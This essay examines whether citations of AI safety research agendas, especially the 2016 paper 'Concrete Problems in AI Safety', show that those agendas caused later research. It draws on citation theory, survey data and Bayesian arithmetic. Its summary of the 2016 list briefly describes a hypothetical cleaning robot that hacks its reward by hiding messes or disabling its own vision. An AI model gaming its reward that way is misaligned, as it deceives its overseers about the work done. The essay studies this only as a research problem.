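# Why citing an AI safety agenda does not show that the agenda caused the research

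## What an AI safety agenda is, and what it would mean for one to cause research

AI safety research is technical work on finding and preventing behaviour in AI systems that their designers did not intend. This is roughly the definition in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The definition excludes legal, political and social research, but the term is still imprecise. CSET describes AI safety as a "fuzzy catch-all" for a range of problems and approaches.

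A research agenda is a published list of problems or directions that its authors want other people to work on. AI safety has many. The Singapore Consensus began with an international meeting of scientists in April 2025, and its first edition sorted research topics into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, added society's resilience to failures and misuse. The contributors hope, among other things, to inform research funding, so such an agenda can influence researchers who never read it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) is another list, published five months earlier. Five of its 29 authors also worked on the 2026 Singapore document.

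### The 2016 list

The best-known agenda in the field is ten years old. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The six authors worked at Google Brain (then one of Google's AI research groups), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system (an "agent") learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. To illustrate the problems, the authors imagine a robot that cleans offices:

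- Avoiding negative side effects: how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking: how to stop it from covering up messes, or switching off its own vision, when its reward depends on seeing no mess.
- Scalable oversight: how to train it well when people can check its work only now and then.
- Safe exploration: how to let it try out mopping strategies without trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
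- Robustness to distributional shift: how to make it behave sensibly in surroundings unlike the ones it trained in.

Each problem came with suggested experiments, some small enough for a student to start on. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues propose giving an agent its reward on only a random 10% of episodes and checking whether it still learns nearly as fast, first in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then in Atari games. For safe exploration, they suggest a suite of toy environments where incautious agents come to harm, but where the dangers follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent could predict them.

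*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was plainly meant to attract followers. OpenAI's announcement on the day of publication, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), ends with the hope that the problems will "inspire more people to work on AI safety research". One day later, Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper "a milestone in setting concrete research objectives". Krakovna was close to the project. The acknowledgements thank her for detailed feedback, and she was writing on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that had supported Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, with a grant. Her praise may well have been right, but hardly anyone had had time to follow the list, so she can only have been judging what the paper might do.

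The citations came later, and in quantity. By August 2025 Google Scholar, Google's index of academic writing, showed 3,661 of them.

### From a famous list to a claim about the field

It is easy to go from a number like that to a statement about cause. A recent example comes from Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, published in August 2026. NeurIPS and ICML are two of the main machine learning conferences, and their position tracks take papers that argue for a view about where research should go. Yang and colleagues audited 191 submissions from 2025 and classed three-quarters of them as proposals to adjust some existing practice. For contrast they describe a handful of older papers that, in their view, shifted the field's agenda. "Concrete Problems" is among them, and they write that its experimental directions "turned out to structure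 much of the subsequent alignment literature". (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting systems to pursue what people actually want.)

The sentence is only an aside in a paper whose main finding is about the make-up of the 2025 submissions, and Yang and colleagues say that their set of older papers is qualitative, small and hand-selected. They suggest that these papers shifted the agenda by giving other researchers something to build on, test or contest, such as a benchmark, a measurement protocol or a programme of experiments. "Concrete Problems" fits that description well. But because the papers were chosen for having shifted the agenda, the set leaves out any that offered equally good experiments and were ignored. The comparison therefore makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how often it operates.

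The verb "structure" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the later papers fit under the five headings, or that researchers took direction from the list. If the list was a good forecast, the papers would fit it even if nobody had followed it. Amodei and colleagues were at least partly forecasting. They expected the five problems to matter more because reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and environments more complex, and systems more autonomous. If they were right about these trends, some of the later research would have happened without the list. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the literature, finds growing numbers of AI safety papers since 2016, the year the list was published, and assumes that the spread of deep learning is part of the reason.

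### Four things "caused" could mean

The counterfactual influence of an agenda is the difference between the research people did and the research they would have done had nobody published the agenda. In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues raise the same kind of question when they discuss how systems cope with unfamiliar data, and recommend asking "what would have happened if the world were different in a certain way". For a research agenda, the different world is one in which the agenda was never published, and nobody can observe that world.

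Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctoral student in 2018 publishes a set of toy environments for testing safe exploration and cites "Concrete Problems" in the introduction. Someone who says that "Concrete Problems" caused this paper could mean any of four things.

- Existence: without the list there would be no such paper. The student would have spent those years on speech recognition.
- Timing: the student would have built the same environments, but in 2020.
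- Content: the student would have worked on safe exploration in 2018 regardless, but would have asked a different question or used a different method, say a mathematical guarantee in place of toy environments.
- Wording: the environments, the experiments and the date would all be the same, and only the introduction would read differently.

The wording claim is true of practically every citing paper, since without the list at least the sentence containing the reference would be different. A statement that an agenda "influenced thousands of papers" can therefore be correct in a sense that hardly matters. The existence claim is much stronger, and it is presumably the one that people who fund or write agendas would most like to make. An effect on timing could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the delay would have been five years or five weeks. A list like the 2016 one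 perhaps has most of its effect on content, because it offers names for problems and ready-made first experiments to people who may already be interested in the area. That is a guess, though, and it needs evidence as the other claims do.

The answer also depends on what else would still exist without the list. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge several forerunners, including a 2015 open letter with a set of research priorities attached and informal writings on AI safety by two of the six authors, which inspired parts of the paper. If the 2016 document alone were missing, the student could still find all of these. Removing the authors' ideas as well would have a bigger effect, but it would no longer be the effect of publishing a list. The definition above counts only the effect of publishing the list, so an agenda can have little counterfactual influence even though its ideas matter a lot,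 because other documents would have carried the same ideas. The two 2026 lists have overlapping authors, so this kind of redundancy is likely there too. If one of them had never come out, the other might have led some of the same people to some of the same problems.

The research that would have happened without the list probably also differs between the five problems. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five and point readers to existing reviews of it, whereas they found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking. A safe exploration paper from 2018 could therefore build on an established literature, so the case for crediting the list should start out weaker than for a paper on side effects. Announcing the list for Google, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that machine learning researchers had already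 thought quite a bit about most of the problems. OpenAI's announcement noted that many were not new, and that some were already making their way into OpenAI Gym, its collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether drafts and conversations were influencing the Gym work before publication or that work was going on regardless.

An agenda's effect on one paper can differ from its effect on the whole field. Even if the student would never have built the environments without the list, somebody else might have built something similar a year later. The existence claim would then hold for the paper, but only a timing claim would hold for the field. The list may also have drawn the student away from a different safety problem. In that case, the field gained a paper on safe exploration but lost one on something else, and a count of papers on the listed topics would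 include only the gain.

### What a citation adds to the case

A citation shows only that at least one author knew of the agenda by the time they finished the final version. They may not have read it closely, or known of it when they chose the project, which could have been years earlier. For example, a reviewer may have asked for the reference a month before publication.

The sentence around a citation sometimes adds evidence of influence, but sometimes it adds less than it seems to. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), itself a research agenda, says that it builds on earlier taxonomies and problem definitions, then names eight works, with "Concrete Problems" third, followed by "and others". This acknowledges a debt to the whole list, but it isn't obvious that the 2018 agenda would have come out differently if any single work were missing. A survey of research topics from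 the Future of Life Institute notes that it "borrows heavily" from "Concrete Problems" and a few other named agendas. A content effect is much easier to believe there, since the survey is largely a list of topics and says where many of them came from.

Most citations come without such a note, and for those the useful question is how much the bare fact of citing should move anyone's estimate. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

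odds after seeing the citation = odds before × (chance of citing if the list caused the paper ÷ chance of citing if it did not)

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, the fraction in brackets. If researchers would cite the list about as often whether or not it caused their research, the ratio is close to 1 and citations provide almost no evidence that it did, however many there are.

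An example with invented numbers shows how much a citation should change the estimated probability that an agenda caused a paper, where "caused" means an existence or content effect. Suppose the probability is 20% before checking the paper's references, and that authors have a 95% chance of citing an agenda that caused their paper. If the agenda is famous and unaffected authors have a 60% chance of citing it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. A citation then raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.40, which is a probability of 28%. If the agenda is obscure and unaffected authors have only a 5% chance of citing it, the ratio is 19 and a citation raises the probability to 83%.

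The arithmetic may be easier to follow with 100 imaginary papers on each list's topics, of which each list caused 20.

| Out of 100 imaginary papers | Famous list | Obscure list |
|---|---|---|
| The list caused the paper, and the authors cite it | 19 | 19 |
| The list did not cause the paper, but the authors cite it | 48 | 4 |
| All citing papers | 67 | 23 |
| Share of citing papers that the list caused | 28% | 83% |

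In this example, the two lists have the same influence, but the famous list gets almost three times as many citations. Someone comparing the counts would conclude that the famous one had more influence, though all of its extra citations come from papers it had no effect on.

A missing citation, however, is fairly strong evidence that an agenda did not cause a paper. With the famous list, 33 of the 100 papers do not cite it, and the list caused only one of those 33, so the estimated chance that it caused a paper drops from 20% to 3% for a paper without the citation. This assumes that researchers nearly always cite a list that influenced them. That seems doubtful for an agenda that works through a funder or supervisor, because the researcher may never learn where the topic came from.

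The starting estimate for "Concrete Problems" may need to be higher than the 20% used for both lists. A list may have become famous because people followed it, and surveyed authors report that the highly cited works among their references influenced them more often than the rest did. But with the famous list's ratio of 1.6, the estimate would have to start at 75% to reach 83%. Anyone who starts there is already mostly convinced, and needs a reason other than the citation.

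The numbers also don't imply that the 2016 list had little influence. If the true share were 28%, roughly a thousand of the 3,661 citations would come from papers that the list changed, which would be an extraordinary record for any document. The citations alone cannot show whether the figure is a thousand or a hundred, or which papers it includes. The estimate is particularly sensitive to the 60% figure for how often researchers cite the list in work they would have done anyway. Halving that figure to 30% raises the estimate after a citation to 44%.

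## Why authors cite, and how often a cited paper shaped the work

How often researchers cite work that had no effect on them depends on why they cite, and sociologists of science have two main theories of that. Robert Merton held that a reference acknowledges an intellectual debt. Scientists cite their peers because they think it fair to give credit, and because they hope to receive some in return. If that is right, a citation count is a decent measure of influence. The rival theory goes back to a 1977 article by Gilbert, who saw references as tools of persuasion. He argued that authors choose works by reputable people for the support their names lend to a claim, more than for what the works contain. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2018) review the empirical studies behind both theories in *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications*. They report that, according to critics, Merton's theory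 explains only some citing decisions, or none.

An author can owe a debt to a famous paper and also be glad to mention it, but the theories lead to very different readings of the same citation. Suppose the doctoral student with the toy environments writes that safe exploration is an important open problem and cites "Concrete Problems". A follower of Merton would conclude that the student took the problem from the list, while a follower of Gilbert would conclude that the student wanted to convince reviewers that the problem matters and chose a paper by researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI as the most persuasive citation. An agenda seems unusually well suited to this use, since much of it consists of claims that certain problems are important.

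Nicolaisen, an information scientist, has proposed something in between. He argues that citing stays honest "to a tolerable degree" because knowledgeable readers may spot misleading references and criticize them. He expects more deceit in young fields, which have fewer skilled critics, and AI safety was young in 2016. Tahamtan and Bornmann note that nobody had formally tested the theory. Even if it is right, the threat of criticism probably does little to prevent needless references to a famous list, because a reviewer would be unlikely to criticize a paper on safe exploration for citing "Concrete Problems", whatever the reason for the citation.

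Some motives for citing are more practical than either theory implies. Adena (2019), in *Discussion of "How we cite"*, lists several: the cited work started the field, it appeared in the journal where the citing authors hope to publish, its authors are likely to referee the new paper, or an editor asked for the citation. Any of these can lead researchers to cite a work that had no effect on their research.

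### Perfunctory citations

A perfunctory citation is one that a paper could drop without changing its question, method or argument. The term goes back to 1975 studies by Moravcsik and Murugesan and by Chubin and Moitra, which sorted references by their role in the citing text. A perfunctory citation is also ceremonial if the author includes it out of custom or deference, because the field expects people to cite the work.

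Estimates of how common such citations are vary a lot. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) cites a 2008 review of earlier studies, which reported that up to 50% of citations are perfunctory and up to 40% are persuasive, meaning that they lend authority to an argument without adding to its content. These percentages shouldn't be added together, because they are the top ends of ranges from studies that used different categories. Bornmann and Leibel also report a 2025 study by Donner and colleagues, in which around half of the citations in Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, merely mentioned earlier work as background.

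However, *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) points out that authors don't always make it obvious in print that a work influenced them. Anyone who sorts citations by reading the citing text will therefore class too many as rhetorical.

The problem is probably worse for agendas than for most papers. If an agenda affects a project, it is likely to do so when somebody chooses the topic, long before there is a text to cite it in. The finished paper may cite the agenda once, in a string of references in the introduction. An editor could delete that citation without changing anything else, so it is perfunctory by the definition above, even if the project would not exist without the agenda. A high share of perfunctory citations is therefore weaker evidence against influence than it seems.

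Citation counts are also a poor guide to which papers a work influenced. Bornmann and Leibel illustrate this with an invented example in which they stipulate which of five papers each of ten citing papers drew on. The most cited of the five has seven citations, but only two come from papers that drew on it, and three other papers drew on it without citing it. The second most cited has six citations, although all ten papers drew on it. It therefore influenced twice as many papers as the most cited one but has fewer citations. Another of the five influenced four papers and has four citations, but two of those citations come from papers that did not draw on it.

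Bornmann and Leibel invented these numbers, so the numbers are not evidence of real error rates. They use them to distinguish citation bias, where authors systematically cite certain works too much or too little, from citation noise, the scatter in what individual authors decide to cite. They think researchers have neglected noise. They take no position on whether universities and funders should stop using citation counts, but they argue that anyone who uses a count to measure influence is tacitly assuming that Merton was right about how people behave. Bornmann and Leibel also assume that authors can usually tell whether they drew on a work. That is plausible for a method or a result, but less so for the idea that a problem is worth working on, which people can pick up from several places at once.

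### What 9,380 authors reported

In February and March 2018, Teplitskiy and colleagues emailed 63,049 corresponding authors who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two specific references in one of those papers. To choose the references, they started with works published in 2000, 2005 and 2010 in 15 fields. They ranked the works within each field and year by citations, drew five at random from every percentile, and looked for five papers from 2015 that cited each one. They received completed surveys from 9,380 authors, covering 17,154 references.

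The main question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (very minor) to 5 (very major), with examples to clarify the levels. A minor influence affected a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion. A moderate influence affected an important part, for instance by prompting an additional analysis. A major influence affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, and a very major one motivated the entire project.

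The scale matches fairly well what people might mean when they say an agenda caused a paper. The two lowest answers are close to the wording claim, "major" to the content claim, and "very major" to the existence claim. No answer corresponds to timing. The match is imperfect for "very major", because an author can truthfully say that a work motivated the project even if something else would have motivated much the same project a month later. The answers measure influence as authors remember it, which may be greater than the counterfactual influence.

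In the survey, 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence, excluding self-citations and the authors who took part in an experiment on citation counts. Across the whole survey, 17.6% had a major or very major influence, which leaves a little under 30% in the middle. Duede, one of the survey's authors, wrote in Social Science Space (2022) that the belief that citations account for influence is false "in the majority of cases". The 53.6% figure supports this, but nearly half of the references affected at least an important part of the paper, so the survey doesn't support the idea that citing is mostly empty ritual. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, conclude from 41 studies that only a small percentage of citations are influential. In the survey, the share is 17.6% if only major influence counts, and about 46% if affecting an important part of the paper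 is enough.

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues' 2020 preprint, *Citations Systematically Misrepresent the Quality and Impact of Research Articles*, contains a figure on timing that is missing from the published version. Authors had found 58.2% of the references before the project began or in its early stages, such as design and data collection. The other 42% or so arrived too late to have prompted the project, and they also had less influence in general. (References that authors add late often serve to frame work already under way.)

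Finding a reference early does not guarantee that it influenced the work either. Even if every reference with major influence was found early, about two fifths of all references were found early and did not have major influence. Evidence that a researcher knew of an agenda before starting a project therefore rules out the possibility that the researcher found it later, but is far from showing that the agenda shaped the project.

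### Citations to famous papers

The averages above mostly describe citations to fairly obscure work. According to the supplement to *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, the median reference in the data went to a paper with 21 citations. "Concrete Problems" has well over a hundred times as many, so the averages may be a poor guide to its influence if famous papers shape the work that cites them more or less often than obscure ones do.

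There are good reasons to expect famous papers to attract either a higher or a lower proportion of empty references than other papers. If Gilbert was right, the proportion should be higher, because famous names persuade best. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention two classics that fit this pattern. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star complained that people citing her paper on "boundary objects" tended to miss key features of the concept, and a study of a classic paper on institutions by DiMaggio and Powell found that many citations were only loosely connected to its contents. Authors do seem to favour works that others have cited a lot. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe a comparison of 67,578 pairs of healthcare studies on the same topic and of the same age, in which the study that authors chose to cite had on average about three times as many citations as the one they passed over. On the other hand,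 famous papers may be famous because they are good, and researchers may read them earlier and more carefully.

In the survey, influence went up with fame. For the same author, a tenfold increase in a work's citations went with a rise of about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. That is a small effect: the step from one citation to 10,000 adds roughly half a point. It shows up more clearly in the chance that a reference had major or very major influence, which Teplitskiy and colleagues model with a logistic regression. Their slope, together with their estimate for a paper with a single citation, gives approximately:

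log-odds of major influence = −2.72 + 0.343 × log₁₀(citations)

Each tenfold increase in citations multiplies the odds by about 1.4. In the table, the rows for 1, 1,000 and 10,000 citations are published estimates, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Citations the paper already has | Modelled chance of major influence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 8.5% |
| 100 | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 15.6% |
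| 10,000 | 20.6% |

On these figures, a citation to a very famous paper is about three times as likely to reflect major influence as a citation to a paper that hardly anyone has cited. Even so, about four in five authors who cite a famous paper report no major influence from it.

The upward trend in this table is more reliable than the levels. Across the whole survey, 17.6% of references had major influence, and most references were to papers with few citations. A paper with 1,000 citations should therefore be above 17.6%, but the model puts it at 15.6%. This is probably because the model holds other things fixed, such as who the author is and how much they know about the topic, so its curve describes one particular kind of reference and can be below the average for all references. A different regression in the 2020 preprint gives about 10% for a work with one citation and roughly three times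 that for works with 3,162 or more.

With 3,661 citations, "Concrete Problems" is in that top group. Under the published model, each citation would have about an 18% chance of reflecting major influence, which implies about 670 citing papers. At the preprint's rate of about one third, the number would be about 1,200. The survey used Web of Science counts, which are usually lower than Google Scholar's, but halving the count lowers the estimated chance only from 18% to 17%. These figures are a starting point for someone who knows only that the paper is famous, and "Concrete Problems" could be as unusual as the paper on boundary objects.

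The survey directly measures the share of citing papers that a work influenced, and on average that share rises with fame. This is consistent with the arithmetic for the famous and the obscure list, where a citation to the famous one was much weaker evidence, because that example assumed that both lists had the same influence. In the survey fields, famous papers have more influence on average. The survey can't show how often uninfluenced authors cite a famous work, because Teplitskiy and colleagues only asked people who had cited it. Famous papers may well attract both more needless references and more serious readers.

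Talking to the University of Michigan School of Information, Teplitskiy compared one paper with 1,000 citations to 100 papers with ten each, and said that with the latter "you're almost invisible". By the formula above, the single paper would have had a major influence on about 156 citing papers and the other 100 on about 85 between them, which is fewer but far from invisible.

### An experiment with citation counts

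Teplitskiy and colleagues also ran an experiment within the survey to test whether a paper's fame changes how researchers see it. They showed a random 15% of respondents each reference's citation count and its percentile rank within its field and year. All respondents rated each reference from 1 to 99 for overall quality, novelty, significance, validity and generalizability.

Showing the citation count lowered the ratings of works in the bottom half of the citation ranking. Their overall quality rating fell by about 2.9 points and generalizability by 4.9. Validity fell by about two points, which could have been chance. The count made no substantial difference to ratings of works in the top half. When the researchers fitted straight lines to the results, they found that showing the count lowered the perceived quality of roughly the bottom 90% of papers. These effects are modest, at 0.15 to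 0.23 standard deviations. Teplitskiy and colleagues suspect that the true effects are larger, because respondents had already cited the works and many must have had some idea of how well known they were.

Adena, discussing an earlier version of the project, was less convinced. She argued that respondents who have just read that a paper ranks near the bottom may feel unable to call it excellent, and may give the answer they think is expected. She also pointed out that everyone could see the journal and the authors' names, which may be stronger signals of status than the citation count. Given these objections, it is unclear how much the drop in ratings reflects researchers' real opinions. She suggested having people read new articles with and without names, journals and citation counts, and then tracking what they cite.

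If citation counts do affect how good a paper seems, an agenda could become influential partly by being well known. The survey data are consistent with the later steps of this process. Authors tended to find highly cited works earlier, more often through colleagues or talks, and to know their contents better. But only the step from citation counts to perceived quality was tested by experiment, and the rest is correlation. Given the modest effects, Teplitskiy and colleagues think famous papers have more influence mainly because they are better. The experiment also found that low citation counts made papers seem worse, while high counts hardly made them seem better. If the same holds in AI safety, readers would be less likely to judge a good agenda fairly when it has few citations.

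### Why the 2018 findings were different

The result about famous papers is newer and less settled than the 2022 paper alone would suggest. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong*, a preliminary report by Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2018), found that highly and sparsely cited works had equal influence per citation. It also found that citing authors knew the content of famous references less well, whereas the 2022 paper found that they knew it better. The researchers took the 2018 findings as support for the persuasion theory and called for a "radical reassessment" of the role of citation. In 2022, they described citation counts as a reasonable proxy for influence for most papers and an underestimate for the most famous ones.

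The share of citations with minor or very minor influence was more than 60% in the early findings and 54% later, most likely because the data changed. Times Higher Education's *Academics cite work 'they don't know particularly well'* (2018) reported that the early findings came from a pilot survey in six fields, with the full results still under analysis. Teplitskiy and colleagues excluded fields used in an earlier pilot when they chose the 15 for the main survey, so the two sets of results appear to come from entirely different disciplines. The analysis may have changed too. The 2022 paper compares two references from the same author, which addresses one of Adena's worries, that people who cite top papers might differ from people who cite obscure ones.

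The 2022 version deserves more weight because it comes from a finished analysis and covers a wider range of fields. But if the pilot result was not due to chance, the link between fame and influence differs between disciplines, and it isn't clear which group AI safety would belong to.

### How far the figures carry over to AI safety agendas

Computer science is not among the survey's 15 fields. The nearest are electrical and electronic engineering and telecommunications, and the others range from oncology to linguistics. Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for fields that Web of Science covers well and where journals have high citation scores, whereas machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences and often post their papers online first. The spread of answers was broadly similar across fields, and "moderate" was the most common answer only in physical chemistry and applied physics.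 That is some reason to expect similar answers from machine learning researchers, though the pilot is a reason for caution.

The works that Teplitskiy and colleagues started from were also about 5, 10 or 15 years old when authors cited them. By contrast, the student who cites "Concrete Problems" in 2018 is citing a two-year-old paper in a fast-growing field. A recent agenda has had less time to become a customary reference, so early citations may reflect influence more often than later ones.

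Only 15% of invited authors completed the survey. Men were somewhat more likely to answer, and authors in high-impact journals slightly less likely. Response rates ranged from 12.9% in oncology to 34.1% in the history and philosophy of science. These differences are small enough to accept. A more serious problem is that people may have answered more readily when they remembered the reference well. If so, the true share of references with a major influence would be lower than 17.6%.

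Self-reports also have weaknesses. Respondents were recalling papers from about three years earlier, and Adena suggested that those who had forgotten their motives would give random or middling answers. She also expected people to be reluctant to call a work worthless after citing it, because they want to be consistent. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested for a related bias, in which respondents exaggerate the influence of prestigious works to look good. If they were doing this, reminding them of a work's citation count should have raised their ratings of its influence, but the supplement reports no detectable effect. The test can't rule out a wish to be consistent, which wouldn't depend on seeing the citation count.

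People can also underestimate what influenced them, or not know what did. Respondents rated references that a co-author had added about 0.27 points lower for influence than references they had added themselves. Some of that gap may be real, but some may arise because the corresponding author, who answered the survey, doesn't know why a colleague wanted the reference. Machine learning papers often have many authors. If a student found the topic in an agenda and a senior colleague answers the survey, the agenda's influence could easily go unreported.

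Finally, Teplitskiy and colleagues did not separate papers that report findings from papers that list problems. An ordinary paper can partly influence later work by supplying a method, a dataset, or a result to check. An agenda offers less of this. A researcher may take a topic or a suggested experiment from it, which would count as major or very major influence, but otherwise there isn't much to use beyond the name of a problem and the claim that it matters. Answers about agendas might therefore cluster at the two ends of the scale, with fewer in the middle than for other papers. This is a guess, and even if it is right, the share at the top could be higher or lower than 18%.

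## Citing a well-known list to frame work already planned

Some of the references that authors add late are framing citations, which they use to present a project as important when they chose it for other reasons. Suppose, as another invented example, that a university researcher decides in early 2017 to improve speech recognition in moving cars. Systems that transcribe well in a quiet room make many mistakes over engine noise, and a carmaker wants that fixed. The researcher has chosen the question and the method without having read "Concrete Problems."

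A researcher might first cite the agenda in a grant application. Suppose a funder has called for proposals on safe and reliable AI, and the researcher finds the list while looking for ways to fit the call. The researcher then adds to the proposal that robustness to distributional shift is one of five open problems in AI safety. The planned experiments do not change, but the researcher can now cite people the panel may have heard of who say the problem matters.

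Applicants seem to believe that prominent names help a proposal. *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (Fong and Wilhite, 2017) surveyed academics in 18 disciplines at US universities. Of the more than 2,100 who gave a reason for adding someone to a grant proposal who was not going to contribute much, 60.8% said the person's reputation improved the chances of funding. 15% of respondents said they skew the citations in their proposals towards high-impact journals, even when those citations are of marginal importance. The speech project's citation of an agenda is much more innocent than either practice, because the project really does concern distributional shift.

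The next opportunity to cite an agenda is in the paper's introduction. In *Genre Analysis* (1990), the linguist John Swales described a pattern that introductions to research articles tend to follow. Authors first establish a territory, for instance by claiming that the topic is important and reviewing earlier work on it. They then establish a niche, often by pointing out a gap, and finally occupy the niche by announcing what they did. An agenda supplies both the territory and the gap, whereas a researcher citing an ordinary paper would have to work out what it left undone.

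Swales's pattern is an order of presentation. The speech paper presents the safety problem first, then the gap, then the project, so a reader may assume that the researcher came to them in that order. In the example, the researcher had the project first and then looked for a territory to place it in.

Once the experiments are finished, the researcher has to decide where to send the paper. The organisers of a speech conference would not expect it to mention AI safety, but those of an AI safety workshop would, and citing the list helps show them that the paper belongs. The researcher joins a recognised field and gains readers who would never have opened a speech journal. Anyone who then counts papers on distributional shift that cite "Concrete Problems" will include this one.

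### References that editors and reviewers ask for

A reference can also be added after submission, and the author may have little say in it. Tahamtan and Bornmann propose a model of citing that includes, among the factors outside an author's control, demands from journals or reviewers to cite particular documents.

The best-known evidence concerns editors and comes from a survey of US academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business, which Wilhite and Fong reported in *Science* in 2012. They counted a request as coercive if the editor told authors to add citations to the editor's own journal without saying that the manuscript lacked attribution or suggesting any specific articles, authors or body of work. *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012), a blog post on the study, quotes this definition and adds that respondents named 175 journals. The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics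 to pad their papers with citations* reports that 40% of the 6,672 respondents knew of the practice, and half of those had experienced it. Masip's *Coercive citations in academic journals* (2012) notes that 86% called coercion inappropriate, but 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal known for it.

These answers depend on memory, since the survey asked about the previous five years. In the comments on The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Journal Editors Coerce Authors to Self Cite* (2012), both the post's author and an employee of a publisher on the list raised the possibility of recall bias. Respondents may have confused journals with similar titles or misread a reasonable request. Such mistakes would matter most for journals that only one person named, and less for the overall finding that many authors are willing to add references they don't need.

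The 2017 study covers more fields, including computer science. Fong and Wilhite emailed more than 110,000 academics over five years and received about 12,000 responses. Editors had coerced 14.1% of respondents, and more than 40% said they would pad a manuscript before sending it to a journal with a reputation for coercion. The study overlaps with the earlier one because it includes business and social science responses from 2010, some of which had gone into the *Science* article. Computer scientists' odds of having experienced coercion were about 36% below the average discipline's, and so were their odds of agreeing more strongly that they would pad. Very roughly, that would put the share of computer scientists willing to pad at a third. Assistant professors had about twice the odds of full professors, which makes sense if they need the publication more.

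These figures are relevant here because they show that a large minority of academics will add a reference for strategic reasons and are prepared to say so in a survey. They are not rates of coerced citation to AI safety agendas. A coercive editor wants citations to the editor's own journal, and "Concrete Problems" came out as a preprint, so no journal's ranking gains from a reference to it. The padding question was also hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the people contacted replied.

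Reviewers' requests are closer to the case of an agenda, because a reviewer can ask for a citation to any paper. *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, a study of citation bias in peer review, describes a survey of 220 researchers at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, in which 22.7% said that reviewers had asked them to include unnecessary references to the reviewer's own work. Only a small fraction of the papers that cite "Concrete Problems" can have been reviewed by someone who wrote it. A more likely source of the request is an honest reviewer who knows the list, notices that the speech paper is about distributional shift, and suggests mentioning the connection. The researcher then adds a sentence. A citation added this way is no better evidence that the list caused the research than a coerced one, because the experiments were over before the reviewer saw the paper.

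### Why so much existing work fits a list

The speech project needed little redescribing to fit the 2016 list. Amodei and colleagues introduce distributional shift with the example of a speech system that is trained on clean recordings and performs badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. They define the problem with two data distributions, *p*₀ for the training data and *p*\* for the data the model meets in use. They want the model to perform well on *p*\* often, and to detect when it is performing badly.

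The first of these aims is very broad, because almost no machine learning system is used on exactly the data it was trained on. Amodei and colleagues name anomaly detection, change detection, hypothesis testing and transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another) among the relevant areas, and say that a full review would need its own paper. They also draw on econometrics, where researchers had developed many tools for models that specify only part of how the data are generated. Researchers in all these areas had their own reasons for their work, and most could truthfully cite the list in their next paper.

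One of the methods in the agenda would suit the speech project well. If the correct transcript of a given recording is the same in the car as in the laboratory, the researcher can correct for the change in conditions by giving each training example a weight:

weight of example *x* = *p*\*(*x*) ÷ *p*₀(*x*)

Suppose 10% of the training clips are noisy, compared with half of the clips recorded in cars. If noise is treated as the only difference between the two sets, each noisy training clip gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each clean one gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The system then learns as if half of its training data were noisy. A paper about selling better voice controls and one about AI safety could both use this calculation, and only their introductions would need to differ.

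The second aim, that a model should know when it is performing badly, is narrower. Amodei and colleagues worry about silent failures, and they note that the assumption behind the weights is untestable, so a system relying on it could fail without anyone noticing. A paper that reports only a lower error rate in cars does not address that worry. It still falls under the heading, so a count of papers by topic would include it alongside papers that do address the worry.

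Framing planned work this way is not necessarily misleading. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey of both literatures, matches specific causes of distribution shift to specific safety issues and argues that methods developed for one can help with the other. If that is right, the speech paper may be useful for safety even if its author did not intend it to be. But the stronger the survey's argument is, the less we can infer from a paper's fit with the list about why someone wrote it.

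Distributional shift and safe exploration already had sizeable literatures in 2016, and fewer researchers were studying side effects or reward hacking. The first two problems therefore probably attract more citations from papers that use the list to frame work already planned.

### References suggested by language models

Authors could cite a list without reading it long before language models existed. Bornmann and Leibel describe a "heuristic" approach to citing, in which authors copy references from another paper's list or rely on a cursory reading. Language models could make this much easier. If the speech researcher asked a model today to draft the opening paragraph, the draft might cite a famous agenda the researcher had never heard of.

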